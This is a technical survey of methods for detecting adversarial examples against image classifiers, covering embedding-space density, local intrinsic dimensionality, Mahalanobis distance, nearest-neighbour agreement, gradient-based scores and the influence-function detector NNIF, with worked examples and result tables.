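Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the embedding space is around an input, counting only training images from the class that the classifier predicted. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and $X_t$ is the set of training images with the predicted label $t$, the density is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

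A training image adds 1 to the sum if its embedding coincides with the input's, and almost nothing if it is more than two or three bandwidths $\sigma$ away. A low density suggests that the input is adversarial. Computing the score requires only stored embeddings and a value for $\sigma$, but the result is sensitive to that value. If $\sigma$ is too small, even a benign image can fall in a gap between training points and have a density near zero, while if it is too large, differences in density are smoothed out. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tuned the bandwidth for three networks and got 3.79 on MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN.

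Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits as the basic iterative method altered them. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the predicted label changed. The detector relies on the altered image having left the true class's cluster without fully entering the wrong class's cluster.

Attacks that continued well past the boundary were harder to catch on MNIST, as one might expect, but easier to catch on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 98.0% of images had a lower density than their originals when the attack stopped at the boundary, and 90.5% did when it continued. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 76.4% to 98.8%. Perhaps the longer attack carried the CIFAR-10 images past the wrong class's cluster.

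To catch adversarial examples that end up close to the wrong class, Feinman and colleagues added a second measure. They ran each image through the network 50 times with random units switched off and recorded how much the output varied. They combined the two measures with a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples from all the attacks in the test. The combined detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The negative examples included images with random noise of similar size to the attacks, so the detector could not score well by flagging every altered image. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless found that the density score failed on CIFAR-10.

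### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally crowded surroundings that are arranged quite differently. Ma and colleagues drew an example in which a benign and an adversarial point each had 50 neighbours, at the same average distance and with the same kernel density. What differed was how quickly the neighbours accumulated with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives a dimension, which Ma and colleagues estimated from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

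$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is calculated from a point's distances to its neighbours, and a high value suggests an adversarial input. For example, a point on a line with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. If the point moves 4 units off the line, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7. These are much more alike, so the LID rises to 5.9. An attacker who can change every pixel can push an image off the data manifold in much the same way.

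Finding neighbours among all the training images is slow, so Ma and colleagues searched random batches of 100 benign images, with $k$ set to 20 or 30. They computed one LID per layer, 26 for their CIFAR-10 network, and trained a logistic regression on these values, with adversarial examples as positives and benign and noisy images as negatives. They concede that the estimate is unstable with only 100 images, but argue that the trained combination of LIDs compensates for this.

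Against CW, the LID detector had an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, its AUC was only 82.4%. When FGSM was the only attack used in training, the detector still reached 93.3% against CW on CIFAR-10, so its performance doesn't depend entirely on having trained on the attack it faces. It does seem to depend on which network the adversarial examples are made on. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective against examples made on a different network, which an attacker without access to the classifier would often have to use.

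### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues replaced the stored training points with a summary of each class. They computed the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of every class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how far embeddings spread around their means in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

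The inverse covariance makes a step count for more in a direction where benign embeddings barely vary. A large distance is suspicious. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so in their paper a low score is.)

Lee and colleagues justify the formula with theory. If each class follows a bell curve and all the curves share one covariance, the log-odds between any two classes is a weighted sum of the embedding plus a constant, which is what a softmax classifier computes. But a softmax classifier can also work well on classes of other shapes, so its success doesn't prove that the classes follow bell curves. Lee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they labelled each test image by its nearest class under the Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as the softmax classifier. This shows that the means and covariance capture what separates the classes. It is weaker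 evidence that they describe the thinly populated edges of each cluster, where a detector has to make its decisions.

The full detector adds two steps to the plain distance score. Before measuring, it changes the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which in practice separates normal from abnormal inputs better. It also computes a distance in several layers and takes a weighted sum. In a test with house numbers as the abnormal inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two steps together raised the AUC from 93.9% to 99.1%.

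The layer weights come from a logistic regression, which must be trained on adversarial examples to detect attacks. Lee and colleagues compared training it on the attack they were testing with training it on FGSM alone. They did the same for LID and for a detector that combines kernel density with the classifier's highest softmax probability. The table gives AUCs for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each arrow goes from the AUC after training on the tested attack to the AUC after training on FGSM.

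| Attack | Density and softmax | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 82.3% → 16.2% | 96.3% → 95.4% | 99.6% → 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% → 76.8% | 88.5% → 71.9% | 91.6% → 78.1% |
| CW | 55.9% → 56.3% | 82.2% → 77.5% | 95.8% → 93.9% |

The 16.2% means the detector ranked images almost backwards. Ma and colleagues saw something similar with the dropout measure, whose AUC fell to 2.65% on iterative attacks when the detector was trained on FGSM. They suggest that a long iterative attack moves the image so far past the boundary that the classifier becomes more certain of it than of a benign image. A detector trained to associate uncertainty with attacks then classifies the image as benign.

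LID's AUC against CW on CIFAR-10 is 82.2% here and 98.9% in Ma and colleagues' own paper. The two evaluations used different networks and attack settings. The gap of nearly 17 points is larger than most of the differences between methods that these papers report.

### Agreement among neighbours

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, Papernot and McDaniel's method, looks at the labels of the neighbours and ignores how far away they are. In every layer it finds the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to the input's. For a candidate label $j$, it counts the neighbours that have some other label:

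$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels in layer $\lambda$. To judge whether the count is unusual, the method compares it with counts for a calibration set $A$ of 750 or so benign images, each scored with its correct label:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A : a \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

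The label with the largest $p_j$ becomes the prediction, and that largest value is its credibility. Suppose the network has four layers, and therefore 300 neighbours, and 60 of them disagree with the best label. If 30 of the 750 calibration images had at least 60 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 4%. Low credibility suggests that the input may be adversarial. The procedure needs no adversarial examples, and the calibration set makes the threshold easy to interpret, because flagging every input below 5% should wrongly flag at most about 5% of benign inputs, provided that they resemble the calibration images.

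Deep k-Nearest Neighbors makes its own predictions, so it can sometimes recover the correct label. On SVHN, the CW attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 4.7%, and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors raised it to 80.5%. The basic iterative method also cut accuracy to 4.7%, but Deep k-Nearest Neighbors raised it only to 17.9%. The difference arises in the early layers, where most neighbours of an image attacked with CW still belong to its true class.

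It is less clear how well credibility works as a detection score. Papernot and McDaniel report that most adversarial traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, but they give no AUC. Benign house numbers also had credibilities across the whole range. Cohen and colleagues later compared their influence-based detector, NNIF, with this method, as well as with LID and Mahalanobis distance.

### Different scores for the same input

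A small example shows how these scores can give conflicting results. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the training set has eight images. Four cats are at (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four dogs have the same arrangement 4 units higher, at (−4, 4), (4, 4), (0, 5) and (0, 3). Both clusters are wide and flat, with a variance of 8 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The classifier labels two new inputs, P at (2, 0) and Q at (0, 1.8), as cats because the boundary between the classes is at a height of 2.

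With a bandwidth of 1, the density at P is only $e^{-4} + 2e^{-5} + e^{-36} \approx 0.032$, because no cat is closer than 2 units. Q has a cat 0.8 units away, which alone contributes $e^{-0.64} \approx 0.53$. Kernel density therefore makes P look far more suspicious than Q.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/8 = 0.5$ for P and $1.8^2/0.5 = 6.48$ for Q, even though Q is slightly closer to the cats' centre in ordinary distance. If the cats followed a bell curve, about 78% of them would be further out than P in Mahalanobis distance, and only about 4% would be further out than Q. P's three nearest neighbours are all cats, while Q's are two cats and a dog.

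| Score | P | Q | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.032 | 0.53 | P |
| Kernel density, $\sigma = 3$ | 1.81 | 1.59 | Q |
| LID, $k = 3$ | 27 | 1.4 | P |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 6.48 | Q |
| Neighbours with another label, out of 3 | 0 | 1 | Q |

P is an ordinary cat image that falls in a gap between the stored ones. Q is close to the boundary, where DeepFool or a low-confidence CW attack would leave an image. Tripling the bandwidth reverses the density ranking. P's LID of 27 is far too high for a two-dimensional space. It arises because P's three neighbours are almost equally far away, a coincidence that matters much less with $k = 20$.

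Mahalanobis distance does well here partly because I placed the points in tidy clusters.

 If the cats formed a ring instead, a point in the empty middle would have a distance of zero.

### Which layers to use

Evidence is mixed on which layers help most. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID separated CW examples from benign images only in the last few layers and worked best at the softmax output. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better scores than the last one, including against DeepFool.

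*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested six standard detectors on a CIFAR-10 network against 16 attacks, fitting each detector on benign images only. Five of the six worked best with the last-layer embedding, ahead of a single vector of every hidden activation. Mahalanobis distance on the embedding, reduced to 16 dimensions, had an average AUC of 92.5%, compared with 93.7% for Lee and colleagues' multi-layer version. Earlier layers apparently help a little if each has its own distance and weight, but make detection worse if they are all combined into one vector. The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of layers, since a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign data, had an AUC of 51.2% on the same embedding.

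### Graphs of neighbours

All four scores reduce the neighbourhood to a simple summary and lose the relations among the neighbours. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina et al., 2021) keeps those relations. Its detector finds the benign and adversarial reference examples closest to the input in embedding space and makes each a node in a graph whose links depend on the distances between embeddings. A graph attention network, which updates each node using a weighted mix of the nodes linked to it, then classifies the graph as benign or adversarial. The linking rule and the network are trained together. This method is more flexible than a fixed formula, but it needs adversarial examples both as reference points and as training data.

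A detector built on hidden activations is also tied to one classifier, because another network has different layers and embeddings. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses graphs of intermediate features to adapt a trained detector to a new network.

### GradID and other recent detectors

*Learning to Verify* (2026) still lists distances to class features among the main approaches to detection. It notes that scores based only on the classifier's output take less computation but may miss adversarial examples that the classifier labels with confidence.

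In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) apply intrinsic dimensionality to gradients instead of activations. For each input, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights, which shows how training on that input would change those weights. They add this gradient to a reference set of benign gradients and re-estimate the dimension of the whole set. They flag the input if the new estimate is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for benign inputs. They expect adversarial gradients to have a lower dimension than benign ones, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found for activations, but the two-sided threshold detects a shift in either direction.

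The table shows the share of adversarial examples that GradID detected on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a collection of larger photographs. The strongest competing detector uses halfspace-mass depth, a measure of how central a point is in a dataset. Razmjoo and colleagues took the figures for that detector from earlier work.

| Attack | GradID, CIFAR-10 | Rival, CIFAR-10 | GradID, COCO | Rival, COCO |
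|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.4% | 86.9% | 93.9% | 85.6% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 89.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 98.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| DeepFool | 92.7% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| CW | 100.0% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 75.8% |

These are detection rates, not AUCs, and are reported without a false positive rate. The thresholds imply a rate of about 20%, because a fifth of benign inputs fall outside the 10th to 90th percentile range by definition. On SVHN, Razmjoo and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 85.4%.

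A more serious problem is that GradID computes the loss with the true label. The gradient for the final layer's weights is

$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Take three classes, with the first one correct. A benign image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives $p - e_y = (-0.02, 0.01, 0.01)$. An adversarial image with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 gives $(-0.99, 0.98, 0.01)$, so for embeddings of equal length its gradient is about 57 times as large. Much of the difference that GradID detects may simply be the difference between right and wrong predictions. In deployment nobody has the true label, and anyone who did could catch every successful attack by comparing it with the prediction. Using the predicted label instead would make the gradient small for any confident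 prediction, including a wrong one, so the published rates don't show how GradID would perform in practice.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, return to Mahalanobis distance but give each class its own covariance matrix instead of assuming that all classes share one. Each matrix is the entry-by-entry product of a shared matrix and a class-specific one. To keep odd training images from distorting the estimate, one version uses only the images whose embeddings are most tightly grouped. Another keeps every image but ignores individual embedding values that look wrong. The score is again the smallest distance to any class.

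On CIFAR-10, this framework matched or beat both LID and Lee and colleagues' detector against FGSM and the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than Lee and colleagues' simpler detector against CW and DeepFool. Zhang and colleagues blame unstable covariance estimates, which is plausible because a covariance matrix for a 512-number embedding has 131,328 separate entries and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. They project the embeddings to fewer dimensions to reduce this problem. Lee and colleagues use a single matrix, which they can estimate from all 50,000 training images.

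## How do influence functions and nearest neighbours combine into a detector?

Hidden-layer distances measure where a new input falls among the training images. But the classifier also learned its parameters from those images, and some of them influenced a given prediction more than others. NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions), the detector of Cohen and colleagues, finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and checks whether they are also close to the input. It identifies them with an influence function, which estimates how the loss on one test input would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

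### Deriving the influence function

The direct way to learn what a training example contributed is to delete it, retrain the network and measure the test loss again. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) lists this "leave-one-out" method among the classical ones. Testing each of 49,000 training images this way would take 49,000 rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs no retraining.

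Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The best parameters move by some small amount $\Delta$, and the slope must be zero at the new minimum too:

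$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

Over a short distance, the slope of $R$ changes in proportion to the step. Since it starts at zero, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)$ is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. In the other term $\varepsilon$ is already small, so ignoring the effect of $\Delta$ there costs almost nothing. This leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, which gives

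$$\Delta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

When the parameters move by $\Delta$, the loss on a test input changes by about $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the test loss:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ would lower the test loss, so $z$ is helpful, while a positive value means $z$ is harmful. Deleting an example amounts to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so $-I/n$ estimates the resulting change in test loss.

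The two gradients measure how strongly each example would change the parameters and in which direction. The Hessian accounts for the other training examples. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small move would soon raise the loss on those examples, so $z$ can't shift the parameters far. Where it is nearly flat, $z$ can shift them further.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose the model is $y = \theta x$, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$, and the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Least squares gives $\theta = 4/3$. The second derivative of each point's loss is $x^2$, so the average over the training points is $H = (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2$. If the test point is also (1, 1), the slope of its loss is $(4/3 - 1)\cdot 1 = 1/3$.

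| Training point | Slope of its loss | Movement of $\theta$ per unit of extra weight | Influence on the test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/3 | −1/6 | −0.056 |
| (2, 2) | 4/3 | −2/3 | −0.222 |
| (1, 3) | −5/3 | +5/6 | +0.278 |

Setting $\theta = 1$ would fit the test point perfectly, but the fitted line is too steep for it. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) are helpful because they pull the line down, and the point (1, 3) is harmful because it pulls the line up.

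Refitting confirms the formula for small changes. An extra weight of 0.01 on (1, 3) raises the test loss by 0.00280, close to the predicted 0.00278. Deleting a point is a much larger change when there are only three. The formula predicts that deleting (1, 3) would cut the test loss by 0.093, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 0.056. It actually falls to zero. Removing one example from a training set of 49,000 is a far smaller change.

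The most helpful point here is also the farthest from the test input. Both (1, 1) and (1, 3) have the same $x$ as the test point, yet one is mildly helpful and the other is harmful. Koh and Liang found the same thing in a real network they trained to tell dogs from fish. Some of the most helpful training images for one test image of a fish were dogs. The mathematics does not guarantee that influential examples are near neighbours, so NNIF depends on an empirical claim that they usually are.

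### Inverting the Hessian of a deep network

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would fill four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. Koh and Liang never build it. They use the fact that multiplying one training example's Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing that example's gradient. For each test input they solve once for

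$$s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

after which the influence of any training example is just $-s\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

One way to find $s$ is to start from the test gradient $v$ and repeat the update

$$u \leftarrow v + (I - H)\,u$$

This adds up the series $v + (I-H)v + (I-H)^2v + \dots$, which converges to $H^{-1}v$ if the curvature is small enough. If it isn't, one divides the Hessian by a constant, called the scale, and then divides the result by the same constant. In the one-parameter example, a scale of 4 turns $H = 2$ into 0.5. Starting from $v = 1$, the estimates 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... approach 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, the correct inverse. In a network, each update uses one random training example or a small batch instead of averaging over the whole training set, and averaging several runs reduces the noise.

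The derivation also assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the loss is convex, curving upwards in every direction. Neither holds for a deep network. The loss may curve downwards in some directions, and a step computed with the inverse Hessian would then go uphill where it should go downhill. Koh and Liang correct for this with damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. This makes the inverse usable by treating the loss as if it curved upwards more than it does. Damping also has a side effect that matters for the detector described below, which needs less computation.

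### The NNIF algorithm

For a new input, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They compute the influence of each training image on the loss for this input, and keep the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful images.
2. They order the training images by L2 distance from the input in embedding space. For each of the $2M$ images they kept, they note its rank in that order and its distance.
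3. They give these $4M$ numbers to a logistic regression, which outputs the detection score.

If a helpful image has rank 12, a nearest-neighbour search must return 12 neighbours to include it. Rank and distance carry some of the same information, but in a sparse region of the embedding space, even the nearest neighbour may be far away, so its distance is large although its rank is 1. The detector can also compute these features at all the other hidden layers, which multiplies the number of features by the number of layers.

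To train the logistic regression, Cohen and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each dataset's original training data and discarded those the classifier got wrong. They attacked each remaining image, computed the features of the original and attacked versions, and trained the regression to tell the two apart. Like the LID and multi-layer Mahalanobis detectors, NNIF therefore needs adversarial examples for training.

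They chose $M$ by cross-validation on the same held-out images, separately for each attack and dataset, with values from 30 to 500. Against the elastic-net attack on CIFAR-10 it was 500, which gives 2,000 features from a single layer. The classifier correctly classified 93.7% of the held-out CIFAR-10 images, so there were at most about 1,870 images, benign and attacked together, to train on. With more features than examples, a logistic regression can usually separate its training data perfectly even if the features are uninformative. The test images were separate, so such overfitting would worsen the detector's test results rather than inflate them.

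### Why helpful examples should be near neighbours

Cohen and colleagues start from earlier findings that a nearest-neighbour vote in the embedding space usually agrees with the network's prediction. If the prediction depends on nearby training images, those images should also be among the most helpful to it. For example, Cohen and colleagues take one CIFAR-10 image and project its 25 nearest neighbours and 25 most helpful training images to two dimensions. The two groups are close together for the original image but far apart for its attacked version.

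A simplified version of the influence formula suggests why. Suppose that only the final layer's weights can change, and drop the Hessian. Each gradient then has the form $(p-e_y)\,\phi(x)^\top$, as in GradID. With a prime marking the test input's values, the influence becomes

$$I \approx -\big[(p'-e_{y'})\cdot(p-e_y)\big]\;\big[\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x)\big]$$

The left bracket is positive when the two examples share a label and usually negative when they don't. It is also larger when the network fits the training example badly. The right bracket is largest for long embeddings that point in the same direction as the input's. A very helpful training example therefore has the same label as the input, a similar embedding and a poor fit.

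For a benign image of a truck, the helpful training examples would be unusual trucks from roughly the same part of the embedding space. If an attack makes the model classify the truck as a cat, the helpful examples are cats. But the attack may have moved the image only to the edge of the cats' cluster, where trucks and a few marginal cats are closer to it than the cats that matter most for the label. The helpful examples then have higher nearest-neighbour ranks and are farther from the image. An attack that moved the image deep into the cats' cluster should be harder to detect, since the helpful cats would again be near neighbours.

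This is only a rough guide, because the Hessian can change whether a training image counts as helpful or harmful. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that every training image with the test image's label looked helpful when they left out the Hessian, but many of the harmful images had that label when they included it. Cohen and colleagues' results are closer to the simplified version, since the most harmful images for their benign inputs always came from another class.

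The ranks of individual training examples can be quite erratic. Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, applied NNIF to text, using 6,000 sampled training examples. One of their classifiers predicts whether one sentence follows from another. In one attack, substituting a few words, including "digit of speech" for "figure of speech", changed its prediction from entailment to contradiction. The three most helpful training examples were the input's 2,185th, 4,956th and 5,473rd nearest neighbours, whereas three chosen at random would have an average rank of about 3,000. NNIF detected this attack. It also detected one based on misspellings, although one of the three most helpful examples had a rank of only 266. It missed an attack where the ranks were 2,373, 4,706 and 925. Three examples are weak evidence of how the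 detector works, since Tonni and Dras gave the regression 500 helpful and 500 harmful ones for each input.

### The sign and the label

The formula printed in the NNIF paper has the minus sign, so helpful examples get negative scores. But Algorithm 2, in the supplement, sorts the scores from that formula and takes the largest as the most helpful. An implementation that follows it literally therefore swaps the helpful and harmful lists.

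Cohen and colleagues computed their scores with Darkon, an open-source library. Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017) omits the minus sign, and according to its documentation, a negative value indicates a bad effect on the test loss. Darkon therefore gives the largest scores to the helpful examples, so Algorithm 2 has the right order but the wrong formula. The published results should be unaffected. Sign conventions also differ elsewhere. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks a training example that supports the prediction.

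Computing the loss on a test input requires a label, but the true label is unknown when the detector is in use. NNIF uses the label that the classifier predicted, for both benign and attacked images. For an adversarial example, the "helpful" examples are those that support the wrong prediction, so the attacked truck's helpful examples are cats.

This choice also avoids the problem with GradID, whose gradients depend on the true label. The test gradient is still small for any confident prediction, but scaling it scales every training example's influence by the same factor. This leaves the order of the examples unchanged, and NNIF uses influence only to decide which examples to look up.

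### The cost

Once $s$ is known for an input, computing its dot product with a training example's gradient takes little work. The gradients account for most of the computation or storage, because there is one for every training image and each has one entry per network weight. For a network with a million weights, storing 49,000 gradients would take about 196 gigabytes, and the alternative is to recompute them for every input.

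The computation for each new input grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Training the detector against one attack requires scoring up to 1,000 benign images and 1,000 attacked ones against 49,000 training images, or up to 98 million influence scores. The test sets were ten times as large and would have required up to 980 million. Cohen and colleagues therefore computed test-time influences for only a random sample of 10,000 training images, which cut the number to about 200 million.

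Sampling changes what the features mean. The 50 most helpful images in a random fifth of the training set correspond roughly to the 245 most helpful in the full set. If the neighbour search is also confined to the sample, an image that would have been the 500th neighbour becomes roughly the 100th. But the logistic regression learned its weights from the full training set. The features of benign and attacked images shift together, so this mismatch seems more likely to have lowered the published scores than raised them.

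Cohen and colleagues accept that NNIF is too slow to deploy unless it becomes much faster. They suggest precomputing how strongly each training image influences each class, so that a new input would need only a neighbour search. A faster existing method calculates influence only for an input's nearest neighbours, but Tonni and Dras point out that NNIF can't use it. NNIF looks for influential examples that are not neighbours, which that method would miss.

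### Gradient similarity

A cheaper detector came out a year before NNIF. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, dropped the inverse Hessian and used the plain dot product of the two gradients:

$$GS(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This still requires gradients for training examples, but no longer requires a matrix inversion. Dhaliwal and Shintre compared each input with only a fixed subset of the training data.

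Dhaliwal and Shintre justified the shortcut with an experiment on 1,000 MNIST training images, comparing each image's gradient with the same gradient multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian. The two vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999, and the plain gradient was between 99 and 107 times as long. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian seemed only to divide the gradient by about 100, which they could not explain.

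Damping is a likely explanation. Darkon's version of the recursion converges to $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}v$, where $\lambda$ is the damping setting multiplied by the scale. With the library's defaults of 0.01 and 10,000, $\lambda$ is 100. If the network's curvature is well below 100, the result is about $v/100$ regardless of the Hessian. I don't know whether Dhaliwal and Shintre used these settings, but if they did, their results mostly reflect the damping.

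NNIF's scores may be closer to gradient similarity than its formula implies. One version of Cohen and colleagues' code sets the scale to 200 and updates the estimate only five times for each test image. With Darkon's default damping, five updates shrink the gradient in a direction with a curvature of 20 by only 22% relative to a flat direction. Running the updates to convergence would shrink it by 91%.

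For a given training example, gradient similarity depends on the length of the test input's gradient and the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the training example's. The length shows how sensitive the input's loss is to the weights, and the cosine shows whether the two gradients would move the weights in the same direction. Dhaliwal and Shintre measured both quantities on MNIST and CIFAR2, a set they made from two of CIFAR-10's classes.

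The gradient's length alone is unreliable. On CIFAR2, every DeepFool image had a longer gradient than its original, as expected close to a boundary. When the basic iterative method continued after the label had flipped, only 2% of its images had a longer gradient, because the classifier had become confident of the wrong label. The cosine was more reliable, since the highest cosine with any training example was lower than the original's for 84% of the DeepFool images and 64% of the iterative ones.

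The detector is a logistic regression on the cosines between an input and the fixed subset of training examples. Against attackers who didn't know about it, its AUC was at least 99% on both datasets for all six attacks. However, the perturbations were large, with an FGSM budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR2.

Dhaliwal and Shintre also tested a simpler version of the detector against informed attackers. This version used one threshold for the gradient's length and another for the highest cosine. On MNIST, its AUC was between 87% and 96%, and the successful attacks needed larger perturbations than before. On CIFAR2, its AUC was between 50% and 59%, little better than guessing.

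## How well does the influence detector work, and what does influence add?

NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 tests that Cohen and colleagues ran against attackers unaware of the detector, and tied for the highest in one more. They trained a ResNet-34 network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, attacked each network in six ways, and compared NNIF with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, LID and Mahalanobis distance. Each detector ended in a logistic regression trained on the same attack it was tested on.

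The table gives AUCs in percent for five of the attacks on two of the datasets. NNIF, LID and Mahalanobis distance used all layers of the network. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors used only the embedding, because it did very badly when it used all layers.

| Dataset | Attack | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.81 | 98.18 | 99.80 | 99.96 |
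| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 95.82 | 95.80 | 97.49 | 99.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 96.88 | 97.82 | 96.48 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.83 | 93.24 | 94.74 | 98.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 85.20 | 83.46 | 89.41 | 95.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 93.65 | 92.33 | 99.87 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 76.71 | 51.61 | 62.05 | 77.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 93.77 | 67.83 | 74.43 | 96.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 73.78 | 73.71 | 78.53 | 96.60 |
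| CIFAR-100 | EAD | 78.42 | 51.11 | 62.93 | 74.86 |

All four detectors did well against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, but the gap between Mahalanobis distance's AUC of 97.49% and NNIF's 99.32% is larger than it looks. Given a random attacked image and a random benign one, Mahalanobis distance ranks them in the wrong order about 25 times in 1,000, and NNIF about 7 times.

The detectors differ far more on CIFAR-100. NNIF leads Mahalanobis distance by 18 points against PGD and by 22 against CW. Against DeepFool, it leads Deep k-Nearest Neighbors by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Neither detects DeepFool well, probably because with 100 classes every image is close to a decision boundary. On SVHN, NNIF's AUC was at least 96% against every attack.

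Using more layers sometimes lowered NNIF's AUC. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 84.20% with only the embedding, seven points higher than with every layer. Overfitting is a likely reason, because NNIF had 160 features per layer and at most about 1,416 training images in that test, so nine layers would already give it more features than images. But against PGD, the extra layers raised the AUC from 83.09% to 96.60%, so the early layers evidently contain a lot of evidence about some attacks and little about others.

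### Which features do the work

Cohen and colleagues retrained NNIF's logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with different subsets of its four feature types, using only the embedding. The bottom three rows of the table show competing detectors on the same embedding.

| Features or detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of harmful images | 51.40 | 51.93 | 66.14 | 53.14 |
| Distances to harmful images | 78.99 | 83.23 | 82.11 | 89.97 |
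| Ranks of helpful images | 64.85 | 85.27 | 98.27 | 81.91 |
| Distances to helpful images | 84.19 | 97.41 | 99.79 | 97.27 |
| Both kinds of distance | 86.74 | 97.54 | 99.82 | 98.81 |
| All four kinds of feature | 87.75 | 97.67 | 99.82 | 99.05 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 87.81 | 95.37 | 95.82 | 96.88 |
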